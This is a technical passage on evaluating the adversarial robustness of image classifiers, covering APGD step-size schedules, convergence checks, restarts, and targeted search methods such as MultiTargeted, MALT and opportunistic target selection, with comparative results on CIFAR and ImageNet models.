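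APGD reviews the step size at a series of checkpoints. The first comes after 22% of the iterations. Each later interval is 3 percentage points shorter than the one before it, down to a minimum of 6%. For 100 iterations, this gives the following schedule:

| Checkpoint (iteration) | Steps since the last checkpoint | Improving steps needed to pass the first test | Step size if halved every time (ε = 8/255) |
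|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 22 | 17 | 8/255 |
| 41 | 19 | 15 | 4/255 |
| 57 | 16 | 12 | 2/255 |
| 70 | 13 | 10 | 1/255 |
| 80 | 10 | 8 | 0.5/255 |
| 87 | 7 | 6 | 0.25/255 |
| 93 | 6 | 5 | 0.125/255 |
| 99 | 6 | 5 | 0.0625/255 |

APGD halves the step size if either of two conditions holds. The first is that fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. At iteration 22 the threshold is 16.5 steps, so this condition is met if 16 or fewer steps raised the loss.

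The second condition detects an attack that keeps cycling through the same loss values. If the loss repeatedly rises from 1.0 to 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3 and then drops back to 1.0, three steps in four increase it, but the best loss stays at 1.3. APGD therefore also halves the step size if the best loss so far has not risen since the last checkpoint, unless it already halved the step size at that checkpoint.

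After each halving, APGD goes back to the point with the highest loss found so far and continues from there with the smaller step. The run keeps its history and its remaining iterations, so this is not a restart in the usual sense.

With a budget of 1,000 iterations, APGD reaches its first checkpoint at iteration 220, so it spends longer on large exploratory steps. In Croce and Hein's tests, the loss climbed more slowly under a larger budget but ended higher.

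### APGD against tuned PGD

Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD on 43 models trained for ℓ∞ robustness, using step sizes of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε for PGD, each with and without momentum. Every attack had 100 iterations and five restarts. APGD gave a lower robust accuracy than the best of the six on 32 models with cross-entropy, 37 with the margin loss and 35 with DLR. This is a demanding comparison because the best version of PGD differed from model to model, so an evaluator would have had to run all six to find it.

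The average robust accuracies show how much the step rule and the loss each contribute. The PGD column is for the version that most often did best, which had momentum and a step size of ε/4:

| Loss | PGD | APGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| Margin | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| DLR | 50.47% | 48.53% |

Switching from PGD to APGD lowered the average by one to two points, while switching from cross-entropy to either of the other losses lowered it by four to five and a half points, so an evaluator with time to improve only one setting would gain more from changing the loss.

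APGD mostly did worse than PGD on models where the extreme fixed step of 2ε worked best. Croce and Hein suspect that these defences distort the loss surface so badly that PGD with huge steps, which acts almost like a random search, does better than careful gradient ascent. On most of the other models, a step of 2ε was clearly worse than smaller steps.

### When a short attack picks the wrong model

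Evaluators comparing many models often run a short attack on all of them. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, tested how well such results hold up. They took 42 vision encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of features for other programs to use. They left each encoder unchanged and trained a simple classifier on top of it to recognise 100 ImageNet classes. They then ran PGD with an ℓ2 limit of 0.25 for 10 iterations, and again for 200. Both attacks used two step sizes, with five restarts per step size.

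The survival rate of ViT-B/16 was 60.1% after 10 iterations and 8.4% after 200, while that of DINO ViT-S/16 dropped by only 2.0 points. Of the 42 encoders, 17 lost at least 20 points. The longer attack raised the computing time for the whole pool from 2.15 to 41.03 hours on a GPU.

The survival rate differs slightly from robust accuracy. It covers only images that the model classified correctly before the attack, and an image survives if its true class still scores higher than the class that came second on the unaltered image. Misclassification into any other class does not count. Huang and colleagues found much the same pattern when they included every class.

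To predict which encoders would collapse, they used information that the short attack already provides. Let the margin be the true class's logit minus the rival's. For each image, L is the largest drop in the margin that the gradient at the original image predicts within the limit. D₁ is the actual drop after one full-length step along that gradient, and D₁₀ is the drop that the 10-iteration attack achieves. The drift is then

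drift = (D₁₀ − D₁) / L

It measures how much the attack gained by going beyond a single straight step. Consider two images that both survive the short attack:

| | Original margin | L | D₁ | D₁₀ | Margin left | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | 6.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Image B | 5.0 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 0.025 |

Images A and B both have a margin of 1.0 left, so they count equally toward the survival rate. On image A, repeated steps lowered the margin much more than one step did, and further steps may well remove the last 1.0. On image B, nine extra iterations barely lowered the margin further.

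Huang and colleagues ranked the encoders by median drift and compared this ranking with the later loss of survival. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.811. The 10-iteration survival rate had a correlation of −0.006 with the same loss. Dividing by L matters, because the raw difference between D₁₀ and D₁ had a correlation of only 0.580. The drift result also held on 11 encoders outside the original pool (0.882) and under ℓ∞ (0.819). However, many of the 42 encoders are close relatives, and resampling by family gave a 95% interval of 0.423 to 0.945.

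An evaluator can use drift to decide which models to test more thoroughly. If there is time for only 11 long attacks, running them on the encoders with the highest drift finds 11 of the 17 encoders that lose at least 20 points, while running them on those with the highest survival rates finds five, about as many as a random choice would. The evaluator should compare models by their results under the long attack, since drift indicates how far a figure may fall but not which model will end up most robust. Any model about to rank first also needs a long attack, whatever its drift.

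Low drift doesn't prove safety, because it can also occur when misleading gradients keep ten iterations of PGD from gaining more than one iteration does. The measure also excludes images whose gradient is zero, so it can't detect the failure that large logits cause.

Most of this evidence comes from encoders without adversarial training. Four adversarially trained encoders did no worse at 200 iterations than at 10, but the limit was 0.25, a twelfth of the 3.0 that Scionis and colleagues use for ImageNet. They had large margins at 0.25 and might behave differently at 3.0.

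### Checking that a run has converged

The basic check is to double the number of iterations on the same images and count again how many survive the attack. Suppose that 512 of 1,000 images survive 100 iterations, 498 survive 200 and 497 survive 400. Then 100 iterations were too few, but going from 200 to 400 lowers the survival rate by only 0.1 percentage points.

How strict the check should be depends on the purpose. When Huang and colleagues extended their attack from 200 to 500 iterations, the ranking of encoders by lost survival hardly changed (a correlation of 0.996), but ViT-B/16's survival rate fell from 8.2% to 5.9%. So 200 iterations were enough to place that encoder among the fragile ones, but not to measure its survival rate accurately.

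With APGD, the evaluator has to run the attack separately for each iteration budget. A 400-iteration run is still taking large exploratory steps at iteration 100, so its result at that point can't replace the result of a 100-iteration run.

Robust accuracy may also stop falling because the attack is stuck. PGD with a fixed step levels off below the maximum loss, and PGD with a zero gradient gives the same result after 10 iterations as after 10,000. The evaluator should therefore repeat the doubling test with a different loss and a different step rule. If the second attack settles at a clearly lower robust accuracy, the first one had stalled.

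Recording the iteration at which each image first fails also helps. If many images first fail in the last few iterations, the run was too short. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) recorded these iterations for three small networks that classify pictures of clothing, using 3,000 images per network and 20 iterations of PGD. On one adversarially trained network, the failures were spread over many iterations, even though the average loss had levelled off before the end. An average over thousands of images can look flat while a few of them are still approaching the decision boundary.

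Durgule also argues that average loss curves are a poor guide to robustness, because two networks with similar curves had robust accuracies of 8% and 68%. That comparison is weak because the curves come from attacks with a limit of 0.1 and the accuracies from attacks with a limit of 0.2. At 0.1, the networks' robust accuracies were also similar, at 73% and 75%.

### Dividing compute between steps and restarts

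One run of 1,000 iterations takes as much compute as ten runs of 100 or a hundred runs of 10, but very short runs are usually a poor use of the budget. Huang and colleagues' 10-iteration attack made ten separate runs on each image, but these restarts did not make up for ending every run too early. ViT-B/16 still looked seven times as robust as it did after 200 iterations.

Once a single run has converged, more iterations add little, and restarts are more useful. The simplest restart begins from another random point, but Antoniou and colleagues cite earlier work in which different random starting points produced nearly identical model outputs, so the runs ended in much the same place. One remedy is to push the logits in a random direction for the first few iterations of each run and then maximise the loss.

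Another way to make the runs differ is to change the loss between restarts, as Gowal and colleagues did with Mądry's CIFAR-10 network. PMA similarly alternates which half of its loss it uses in the first stage of each restart.

Using many restarts can be a very inefficient way to get a good result. The developers of one CIFAR-10 model measured a robust accuracy of 52.81% using a variant of PGD with 200 iterations and 180 restarts, or 36,000 iterations per image. Croce and Hein reached 52.85% on the same model with nine APGD runs of 100 iterations each, using a form of DLR that targets a different wrong class in each run.

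An evaluator with a budget of 1,000 iterations per image could first use a few hundred test images to find how many iterations one APGD run needs to converge. If it needs 200, the budget allows five runs from different starting points, for example two with the DLR loss, two with the margin loss and one with cross-entropy. Each run needs to attack only the images that earlier runs failed to break, so later runs take less compute. If the fifth run still breaks more than a handful of images, the budget was too small. The evaluator should add runs or, if there is no time for more, report how many images the last run broke alongside the robust accuracy.

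## Aiming at one wrong class or at many

Papers use "targeted" to describe both an attacker's goal and a search method. A goal is targeted if only one particular wrong answer is useful to the attacker. A search is targeted if each run pushes the image towards one chosen class, even when the evaluator counts every error as a success. The two meanings lead to very different figures, so evaluators have to state which one they mean.

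### When the attacker needs one particular answer

A targeted attack succeeds only if the model outputs the class the attacker chose. For example, someone who wants a face-recognition lock to identify them as the building's manager gains nothing if it identifies them as the cleaner. Carlini and colleagues give the example of malware detection, where a defender may care only about malicious programs that are classified as harmless.

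This is harder than causing any error at all, so more images survive. Suppose two ten-class models each classify 900 of 1,000 test images correctly, and 360 of those 900 have an adversarial example within the limit. On model A, an attacker can push each of the 360 into two of the nine wrong classes. On model B, they can push each into only one. An evaluator now gives every image a random wrong class as its target. Even a perfect search will succeed, on average, on only 360 × 2/9 = 80 images for model A and 40 for model B:

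| | Survive when any error counts | Survive when only the random target counts |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 54.0% | 82.0% |
| Model B | 54.0% | 86.0% |

The 82.0% is not a robust accuracy, because it includes 280 images on which the attacker could have caused some other error. A developer who compared it with a rival's 54.0% would be claiming a 28-point advantage even if the two models were identical. B also scores higher than A on the random-target test, although both are equally vulnerable to an attacker who accepts any error.

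A comparison of two ImageNet networks, one of standard design and one with extra "denoising" blocks, also gave different results depending on which errors counted. Their developers had attacked both with random targets and found the denoising network more robust. Gowal and colleagues counted every error, at a limit of 16/255, and found the two about equally robust against their strongest attack. They note that the results need not conflict. The denoising blocks may have reduced the number of wrong classes an attacker could induce, while leaving at least one for most of the vulnerable images.

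An evaluator who has already aimed at all nine wrong classes can use those runs to compute how often the attack causes any error. An image counts as broken if the model misclassified it in any of the nine runs, even as a class other than the target. For model A, a perfect search would break 360 of the 900 images, or 40%. Averaging the nine targets' success rates would give only 8.9%.

### One rival per run

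Gowal and colleagues built this way of counting into an attack called MultiTargeted. It is ordinary PGD, except that each run maximises the difference between two logits:

Lₜ = zₜ − z_y

Here y is the true class and t is the wrong class that the run targets. The margin loss targets whichever wrong class currently has the highest score, so the target can change between iterations. A MultiTargeted run keeps t fixed, even if another wrong class scores higher.

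For each image, the attack works as follows:

1. Take the first wrong class as t, start from a random point in the allowed region and run PGD on Lₜ.
2. Stop at the first misclassification and count the image as broken, whether or not the prediction is t.
3. If the run ends without an error, start again from another random point until class t has had its share of restarts.
4. Move on to the next wrong class.

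To stay within the compute budget of an untargeted attack, an attack that targets every wrong class has to divide the same number of restarts among those classes, rounding down. With 20 restarts and CIFAR-10's nine wrong classes, each class gets two, for a total of 18 runs. At 200 iterations per run, the attack uses 3,600 iterations on an image that survives, compared with 4,000 for 20 untargeted restarts. The two spare runs can go to the margin loss. Gowal and colleagues also tested a combined attack that treats the margin loss as a tenth loss, so 20 restarts would give each loss two.

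With fewer than nine restarts, some classes get no run, which is unavoidable on datasets with hundreds of classes.

### How an untargeted search climbs the wrong slope

Gowal and colleagues explain the advantage with a model that has one input value and three classes, of which class 0 is correct. The following numbers fit their example. The attacker may change the input by any δ between −1 and 1, and the logit differences are

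z₁ − z₀ = −0.5 + 0.4δ

z₂ − z₀ = −0.5 − 0.7δ

The first difference has a maximum of −0.1, at δ = 1, so an attacker can never make the model predict class 1. The second reaches +0.2 at δ = −1, so an attacker can make it predict class 2.

The margin loss is the larger of the two differences. It is V-shaped, with its minimum at δ = 0. Class 1 is the strongest rival to the right of 0, so a search that starts there climbs to δ = 1 and stops with the prediction still correct. A search that starts to the left climbs to δ = −1 and succeeds. A random start therefore succeeds half the time, and at least one of two restarts succeeds with probability 1 − 0.5² = 75%. MultiTargeted's first run targets class 1 and fails. Its second run maximises z₂ − z₀, which rises towards δ = −1 from every starting point, so it always succeeds.

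The odds are much worse in a second example, where the slope that leads to the error is so short that two untargeted restarts succeed only 25% of the time. Each restart has about a 13% chance of success, so an evaluator would need about 32 to be 99% sure of finding the error, while MultiTargeted still needs two.

### What the proof requires

Gowal and colleagues prove that MultiTargeted always finds the best attack under certain conditions. The model must be linear, meaning each logit is a weighted sum of the input values plus a constant. The difference between two logits then has the same form, so its gradient is the same everywhere.

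The allowed region must be convex, meaning that the straight line between any two allowed points stays inside it. The usual ℓ∞ and ℓ2 regions are both convex. A linear function on a convex region has no local maximum lower than the global one, so a search can't get stuck, and a run reaches the maximum of its logit difference from any starting point. Under ℓ∞, a single step of size 2ε is enough to reach it.

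There must also be at least as many restarts as wrong classes, so that each class gets a run. If the region contains an adversarial example for class t, the run aimed at t ends at a point where zₜ is above z_y, which is enough for the model to misclassify that point. Untargeted search has no such guarantee even on a linear model, because the margin loss can have several separate peaks, though more restarts improve its chances.

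Gowal and colleagues tested how often this matters by drawing a million random linear classifiers with three classes and attacking the input 0 with a limit of 1. When an adversarial example existed, untargeted PGD with two restarts found one 96.16% of the time, while MultiTargeted always found one.

Untargeted search succeeded 92.39% of the time when only one wrong class was within reach, and every time when both were. In one dimension, when both are within reach, either each is predicted at a different end of the range, so both ends are errors, or both logit differences rise towards the same end and there is no other peak to climb.

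In tests with more classes, untargeted search also did worse as the number of reachable wrong classes fell. Gowal and colleagues think good classifiers typically have few such classes. If so, untargeted search overestimates robustness most on the models that are hardest to fool. The percentages apply only to random linear classifiers, but the same pattern could explain why untargeted restarts stop helping on some real networks.

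### Where the guarantee ends

The proof also covers a deep network that is linear throughout the allowed region around an image. Real networks are at best approximately linear there. Earlier studies that Gowal and colleagues cite found that adversarially trained networks behave almost linearly near their training images, which is a reason to expect MultiTargeted to work well on them. On a less linear network, a single logit difference can have several peaks, and one or two runs per class may all miss the highest.

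Untargeted search can be the better choice. Gowal and colleagues constructed an example with two input values, three classes, a linear model and a non-convex allowed region. The worst point lies in the region's top-right corner, and the margin loss leads there from a larger share of starting points than the separate logit differences do. Shifting the original input slightly reverses the result. The example is relevant to real classifiers because, although the allowed region for an image is convex, the early layers of a deep network can distort it before it reaches the final, linear layer.

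One way for untargeted search to win is by changing rivals in the middle of a run. Suppose the logit differences of a nonlinear model vary with δ as follows, in straight lines between the columns:

| δ | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ − z₀ | −0.80 | −0.60 | −0.70 | −0.30 | 0.10 |
| z₂ − z₀ | −1.00 | −0.50 | −0.45 | −0.40 | −0.90 |
| Margin loss | −0.80 | −0.50 | −0.45 | −0.30 | 0.10 |

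The margin loss rises all the way to δ = 1, where the model predicts class 1, so an untargeted search succeeds from any starting point. A run aimed at class 1 gets stuck at δ = −0.5 if it starts left of 0. A run aimed at class 2 moves toward δ = 0.5, where the prediction is still correct. With one run per class, MultiTargeted therefore fails about half the time.

### Results at equal compute

Gowal and colleagues compared MultiTargeted with an untargeted attack at equal numbers of iterations. They tuned the untargeted attack separately for each model and kept MultiTargeted's settings fixed, so the comparison, if anything, favoured the untargeted attack. MultiTargeted gave the lowest accuracy on all four robust CIFAR-10 networks. On three of them, it clearly outperformed the untargeted attack even when it aimed at only the two highest-scoring wrong classes. Extra restarts improved the untargeted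 attack only slightly.

They then ran much longer attacks on models with public leaderboards. One was a CIFAR-10 network trained with TRADES, a method that balances ordinary accuracy against stable predictions around each image. The untargeted and MultiTargeted attacks each used 180,000 iterations per image on CIFAR-10 and 1.8 million on handwritten digits. The combined attack, which adds the margin loss, used about 11% more iterations than MultiTargeted.

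| Model | ε (ℓ∞) | Untargeted | MultiTargeted | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 44.51% | 44.05% | 44.03% |
| TRADES, CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 53.70% | 53.07% | 53.07% |
| Mądry, handwritten digits | 0.3 | 88.21% | 88.43% | 88.36% |

MultiTargeted fooled Mądry's model on 46 more of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images than the untargeted attack did, and the TRADES model on 63 more. On handwritten digits, it succeeded on 22 fewer images than the untargeted attack.

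Other models show a larger gap. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) reports 61.10% accuracy for its strongest CIFAR-10 network under untargeted PGD and 56.30% under MultiTargeted. The untargeted attack used 20 restarts of 200 iterations, while MultiTargeted used that many for each wrong class, about 36,000 iterations in all. The extra compute is unlikely to explain the difference, because an untargeted attack with 1,000 restarts of 100 iterations was slightly less effective than the one with 20 restarts.

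Croce and Hein found the same pattern with the DLR loss, although they gave the untargeted attack five runs and the multi-target attack nine. The multi-target attack gave a lower robust accuracy on 35 of 36 models for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a version with 100 classes) and ImageNet, in one case by 12.5 points. On handwritten digits, the untargeted attack gave the lower robust accuracy on six of nine models, despite having fewer runs.

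The figures of 44.03% and 53.07% were the lowest on their leaderboards in 2019, and later attacks have mostly matched them with less computation. RobustBench lists 44.04% for Mądry's model and 53.08% for TRADES, both from AutoAttack, and nothing lower for either. (Mądry's group released more than one set of weights, so a difference of a hundredth of a point means little.) *LAFEAT*, a 2021 attack that also uses the outputs of a network's intermediate layers, equalled the best TRADES result of its time. Antoniou and colleagues brought the TRADES model down to 53.26% with a single run of 100 iterations that switched between three losses. This is within 0.2 points of MultiTargeted's result, which took 1,800 times as many iterations.

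On handwritten digits, a later attack lowered accuracy further than the combined attack had. A copy of Mądry's leaderboard on Ecosyste.ms lists the combined attack at 88.36% accuracy in August 2019 and a best result of 88.00% in August 2021.

MultiTargeted can still find a few errors that other attacks miss. For 11 CIFAR-10 models, RobustBench records the robust accuracy from the developers' own evaluation, which ran AutoAttack together with MultiTargeted. These accuracies are 0.01 to 0.13 percentage points lower than those from AutoAttack alone.

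### Why handwritten digits are different

Gowal and colleagues suspected that their digit models were too far from linear for MultiTargeted. To check, they collected the gradients of all the logits at 100 random points around test images. If a model is nearly linear, these gradients lie mostly along a few directions. Mądry's digit model and another of the same size turned out to be less linear than the CIFAR-10 networks, while a much smaller digit model was closer to linear. They then attacked all three digit models with runs of 1,000 iterations:

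| Digit model | Untargeted, 180 restarts | MultiTargeted, 20 restarts per class | MultiTargeted, 180 restarts per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | 88.49% | 88.89% | 88.45% |
| Gowal, same size | 91.98% | 92.96% | 92.05% |
| Gowal, smaller | 74.13% | 73.56% | 73.11% |

An untargeted attack with 180 restarts uses the same compute as MultiTargeted with 20 restarts for each of nine classes. On the two larger models, MultiTargeted did worse at this budget, by up to a percentage point. It matched the untargeted attack when given 180 restarts per class, which took nine times the compute. For these models, the number of starting points seems to matter more than the choice of target class. On the smaller model, MultiTargeted did better than the untargeted attack even with 20 restarts per class.

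### Dividing a fixed budget

Splitting the budget among classes helps only if each run is still long enough to converge. Antoniou and colleagues compared one run of 100 iterations with two separate runs of 50, one using cross-entropy and the other the margin loss. The two short runs together gave lower robust accuracy than either loss alone on all 15 CIFAR-10 models. But when they switched losses within a single run of 100 iterations, three losses were sometimes slightly worse than two. They suspect a third of the run was too short for each loss to level off.

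Splitting 100 iterations among nine wrong classes would leave only 11 for each, about as few as in the short attack that made many of the vision encoders look more robust than they were. With only 100 iterations in total, an untargeted run is safer, or one run at each of the top two wrong classes if 50 iterations per run are enough.

A budget of 1,000 iterations per image allows ten runs if each converges in 100 iterations, which is enough for one run at each of CIFAR-10's nine wrong classes and one with the margin loss. If runs need 400 iterations, the same budget allows only two, and shortening them to 111 iterations to target all nine classes would probably make the model look more robust than it is.

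Once the runs are long enough, the best use of the remaining budget depends on the shape of the loss surface. If untargeted restarts have stopped breaking new images, the search may be climbing towards the same unreachable class each time, and the obvious next step is to target the other classes. If restarts are still breaking new images, the model may need more starting points, as the larger digit models did. To decide, the evaluator can run the untargeted and targeted attacks on a few hundred images, with the same number of iterations, and compare which images each one breaks. If each breaks several that the other misses, the full evaluation should include both, and an image should count as robust only if every attack fails on it.

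Carlini and colleagues ask evaluators to state whether an attack was targeted or untargeted. Because "targeted" can refer to either the attack's goal or its search, a report should describe the two separately, for example: "Any wrong class counted as a success. The search aimed at each of the nine wrong classes in turn, with two restarts of 200 iterations per class."

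## Choosing which classes to target

A multi-target search with nine targets covers every wrong class on CIFAR-10, but only nine of 99 on CIFAR-100 and nine of 999 on ImageNet. Running 100 iterations for each of the 999 would take 99,900 iterations per image, so evaluators with many classes have to choose which ones to target. Aiming each run at one class keeps the search from moving towards a different class that it can't reach, but this helps only if the targets include a class it can reach.

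### The nine highest logits

The usual rule is to run the model once on the unaltered image and target the wrong classes with the highest logits. Gowal and colleagues suggested this to limit running time, and AutoAttack targets the top nine.

Gao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack*, measured how much the success rate drops when an attack targets only the top-ranked classes. Their attack tries these classes in order and stops at the first success. On CIFAR-100, targeting the top three reached 99.49% of the success rate of targeting all 99 incorrect classes, in 3.1% of the time. Targeting the top five reached 99.82%, in 5.1% of the time. Ranking the classes on adversarial examples instead of the unaltered image brought little improvement.

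The missing half a percent can matter when comparing models with similar robust accuracy. In one of their CIFAR-100 tests, the full search caused the model to misclassify about 77% of all test images. At that rate, stopping at three targets would overstate robust accuracy by about 0.4 percentage points, and stopping at five by about 0.14. The error from stopping at three is about as large as the 0.41-point gap under AutoAttack between the second and third CIFAR-100 models in the results of Xie and colleagues.

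The rule can miss the nearest class because a logit shows only how far a class's score is below the top score. When the image changes, that gap shrinks much faster for some classes than for others.

### Distance to the boundary

A linear model makes this precise. Let each logit be zᵢ = wᵢ · x + bᵢ, where wᵢ is the logit's gradient. For the true class y and a wrong class t, define the logit gap and the gradient difference:

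gₜ = z_y − zₜ

vₜ = wₜ − w_y

The gap gₜ is positive when class t scores below the true class. A change δ to the image reduces the gap by vₜ · δ, so the two classes tie when vₜ · δ = gₜ.

Under ℓ2, a change of length r reduces the gap fastest if it points along vₜ, and the reduction is then r · ‖vₜ‖₂. Under ℓ∞, every pixel value can move by r at once, each in whichever direction helps, so the reduction is r times the sum of the absolute entries of vₜ, which is its ℓ1 norm. The distances to the boundary are therefore

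ℓ2 distance = gₜ / ‖vₜ‖₂

ℓ∞ distance = gₜ / ‖vₜ‖₁

The best target is the class with the smallest distance. (Both formulas ignore the ends of the pixel range.) Suppose two wrong classes have these values:

| Wrong class | Logit gap | Norm of gradient difference | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| B | 3 | 6 | 0.5 |

The model gives A about seven times the probability of B, so the usual rule ranks A first. With a perturbation limit of 0.7, though, an attack can reach B but not A.

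Using the wrong norm can reverse which class appears nearer. For example, an input might have two values and two classes, C and D, that both have a gap of 3 but have gradient differences of (6, 0) and (4, 4). C is nearer under ℓ2, at 0.50 against 0.53, but D is nearer under ℓ∞, at 0.375 against 0.50, because the attacker can change both values by the full amount. Scionis and colleagues match the norms in this way when their minimum-norm version of APGD first estimates the distance to the boundary.

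### How MALT picks its nine

Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, turned the distance rule into an attack on ordinary networks. MALT stands for Mesoscopic Almost Linearity Targeting, where "mesoscopic" refers to the typical distance between an image and its nearest adversarial example. For each image, the attack works as follows:

1. Run the model on the unaltered image and take the 100 wrong classes with the highest logits as candidates. On CIFAR-100, this means all 99.
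2. Compute the gradient of each candidate's logit, and divide the logit gap by the norm of the gradient difference.
3. Target the nine nearest classes in turn, each with a 100-iteration APGD run that uses a targeted form of the DLR loss.
4. Stop as soon as a run finds an adversarial example.

Scoring the candidates takes about half as many passes as one targeted run. Two older attacks, DeepFool and FAB, use the same linear estimate but choose the nearest class again at every step, while MALT ranks the classes once and keeps each target for a whole run.

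The paper's formula can confuse implementers because it subtracts the true class's logit from the wrong class's, which makes every score negative. The accompanying lemma takes the minimum score, which, read literally, selects the farthest class. But the text describes the smallest ratio of distance to speed, which agrees with the positive form above.

Melamed and colleagues also derived their score for ℓ2 changes but tested it under ℓ∞ limits. Dividing by the ℓ1 norm would fit those limits better, but they did not compare the two versions.

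### Results on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet

Melamed and colleagues compared MALT with AutoAttack on nine models from RobustBench, with attack budgets of 8/255 for CIFAR-100 and 4/255 for ImageNet. The last column of the table gives the difference as a number of images, out of 10,000 for CIFAR-100 and 5,000 for ImageNet. When two models share a design, the table also lists the first author of the paper that introduced each one.

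| Model | AutoAttack | MALT | Extra images broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, WRN-28-10 (Wang) | 38.83% | 38.79% | 4 |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-70-16 (Wang) | 42.67% | 42.66% | 1 |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-28-10 (Cui) | 39.18% | 39.18% | 0 |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-70-16 (Gowal) | 36.88% | 36.81% | 7 |
| ImageNet, Swin-L | 59.90% | 59.84% | 3 |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-L | 58.88% | 58.82% | 3 |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-L+ | 57.96% | 57.94% | 1 |
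| ImageNet, Swin-B | 56.56% | 56.54% | 1 |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-B+ | 56.52% | 56.48% | 2 |

MALT broke every image that AutoAttack broke, and on ImageNet it took about a fifth of the time. On the models tested, one attack with well-chosen targets could replace AutoAttack's four.

For two of the ImageNet images that only MALT broke, the successful targets ranked 18th and 52nd by logit. The usual rule of targeting only the top nine classes would have excluded both.

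Such images are rare, though, and the CIFAR-100 gains are no larger than the variation between runs. APGD starts from random points, so Melamed and colleagues ran MALT five times on each CIFAR-100 model and kept the best result, but took AutoAttack's figures from the RobustBench website. Xie and colleagues list 38.79% for AutoAttack on the first model, the same as MALT's figure. In MALT's favour, Melamed and colleagues say they counted an extra image only if its successful target was outside the top nine logits. On ImageNet, they ran both attacks themselves after noticing that different versions of the software gave slightly different accuracies.

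The table compares two whole attacks, so it does not isolate the effect of the targeting rule. To isolate it, Melamed and colleagues ran the same APGD attack on Swin-L with both rules. Robust accuracy was 59.94% with the nine highest-logit classes as targets and 59.84% with the nine nearest classes, a difference of five images in 5,000. With MALT's targets but cross-entropy as the loss, it was 60.52%, so on this model changing the loss had about seven times the effect of changing the targets.

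The distance rule also tends to place a vulnerable class earlier in the target order. On the same model, a larger share of successes came from the first target under MALT than under the logit rule. Because the search stops at the first success, a better order saves time even when the attack would eventually succeed under either rule.

### How far the linear estimate holds

The distance formula is exact only if the gradients stay the same between the image and the boundary. Melamed and colleagues tested this on Swin-L and a CIFAR-100 network by moving from each test image to the edge of the allowed region in 100 equal steps. At each point they measured

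α = ‖∇N(x₀) − ∇N(x₀ + v)‖ / ‖∇N(x₀)‖

where x₀ is the image, v is the change so far and ∇N is the network's gradient. A linear model would have α = 0 everywhere. In random directions, α stayed very small. Along the gradient, the direction closer to what an attack follows, each single step changed little but the changes added up to a noticeably larger α.

The average α was about the same for both datasets, although an ImageNet image has nearly 50 times as many values. Melamed and colleagues take this as support for near-linearity, which by their definition requires α to shrink, or at least not grow, as images get larger. But two networks of different designs are weak evidence of a trend, and a stable α can still be too large for an accurate ranking.

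Melamed and colleagues also compared the logits on the path from the original image to several adversarial examples with a linear prediction made from the original image, and the two were usually close. The exception was the image whose successful attack targeted the 52nd-ranked class. They suspect that networks are less linear around images that are hard to attack. If so, the estimate is least reliable on the images where the choice of targets matters most.

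Their theorem covers much simpler networks, with two layers, a single output, and a smooth activation function whose slope never approaches zero (which excludes the common ReLU). It also assumes that the training data lie in a low-dimensional flat subspace. They prove that, under these conditions, the gradient changes little relative to its size when an image moves at right angles to that subspace. This makes near-linearity more plausible, but it does not prove that MALT's order is right for a network like Swin-L, because a network with one output has no rival classes to rank.

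An inaccurate score can waste a run on a distant class or exclude a nearby one, but it cannot produce a false success. Melamed and colleagues also scored all the ImageNet classes on Swin-L to check whether 100 candidates were too few. Robust accuracy stayed at 59.84%.

### The logit rule in 2026

In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues still aimed their targeted runs at the nine wrong classes with the highest logits, on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They built their attack ensembles by repeatedly allocating passes to whichever run improved the ensemble most per pass. Of the 12,000 passes in the largest ensemble, targeted runs received 4,700 under ℓ2 but only 100 under ℓ∞, where restarts took most of the budget.

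The ℓ∞ figure is weak evidence against targeting on large label sets. Twelve of the 17 models used to build the ensembles were CIFAR-10 models, which have only nine possible targets. The procedure also ranked classes by confidence and never gave a class more passes than the one ranked just above it. A near class ranked ninth could be targeted only after the eight above it, and a near class ranked 18th could not be targeted at all. Ranking classes by distance might have given targeted runs a larger share.

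### When the attacker has no gradients

An attacker who sees only a model's output probabilities cannot compute the distance rule directly. Many black-box attacks therefore run untargeted and keep any change that lowers the true class's probability. Tariolle and Yger (2026), in *Opportunistic Target Selection*, argue that this wastes calls to the model, because the lost probability spreads over many wrong classes and the search drifts between them. Their method, OTS, runs the attack untargeted for a few iterations, picks the wrong class with the highest probability at that point, and targets it until the model misclassifies the input or the budget runs out.

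They tested OTS on 100 ImageNet images at 8/255 with up to 10,000 iterations. SimBA changes the image by one preset pattern at a time, and Square Attack changes random square patches. An iteration takes one target call for Square Attack and about 1.5 for SimBA. The largest gains were on ResNet-50, an ordinary network without adversarial training:

| Target on ResNet-50 | SimBA success | Square Attack success (cross-entropy) |
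|---|---|---|
| None (untargeted) | 43% | 81% |
| Random wrong class | 14% | 53% |
| Class chosen by OTS | 70% | 94% |

Committing to a poor target weakens an attack. Most of the 999 wrong classes are far from any given image, so a randomly chosen target is usually a poor one.

The exploratory phase adds little. In a separate set of runs, Tariolle and Yger skipped it and targeted the runner-up class on the unaltered image. SimBA succeeded on 79% of images, compared with 80% using the full method, and Square Attack succeeded on 96% either way. With SimBA, OTS chose the same runner-up class in every run. Square Attack's patches change the ranking more, and five exploratory iterations raised its success rate to 99%, a gain of only three images.

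This result is consistent with MALT's successes on low-ranked classes. An attack on an ordinary network can usually reach several wrong classes, so targeting the runner-up is often enough. MALT's extra successes were on a handful of images where AutoAttack had failed against some of the most robust models available.

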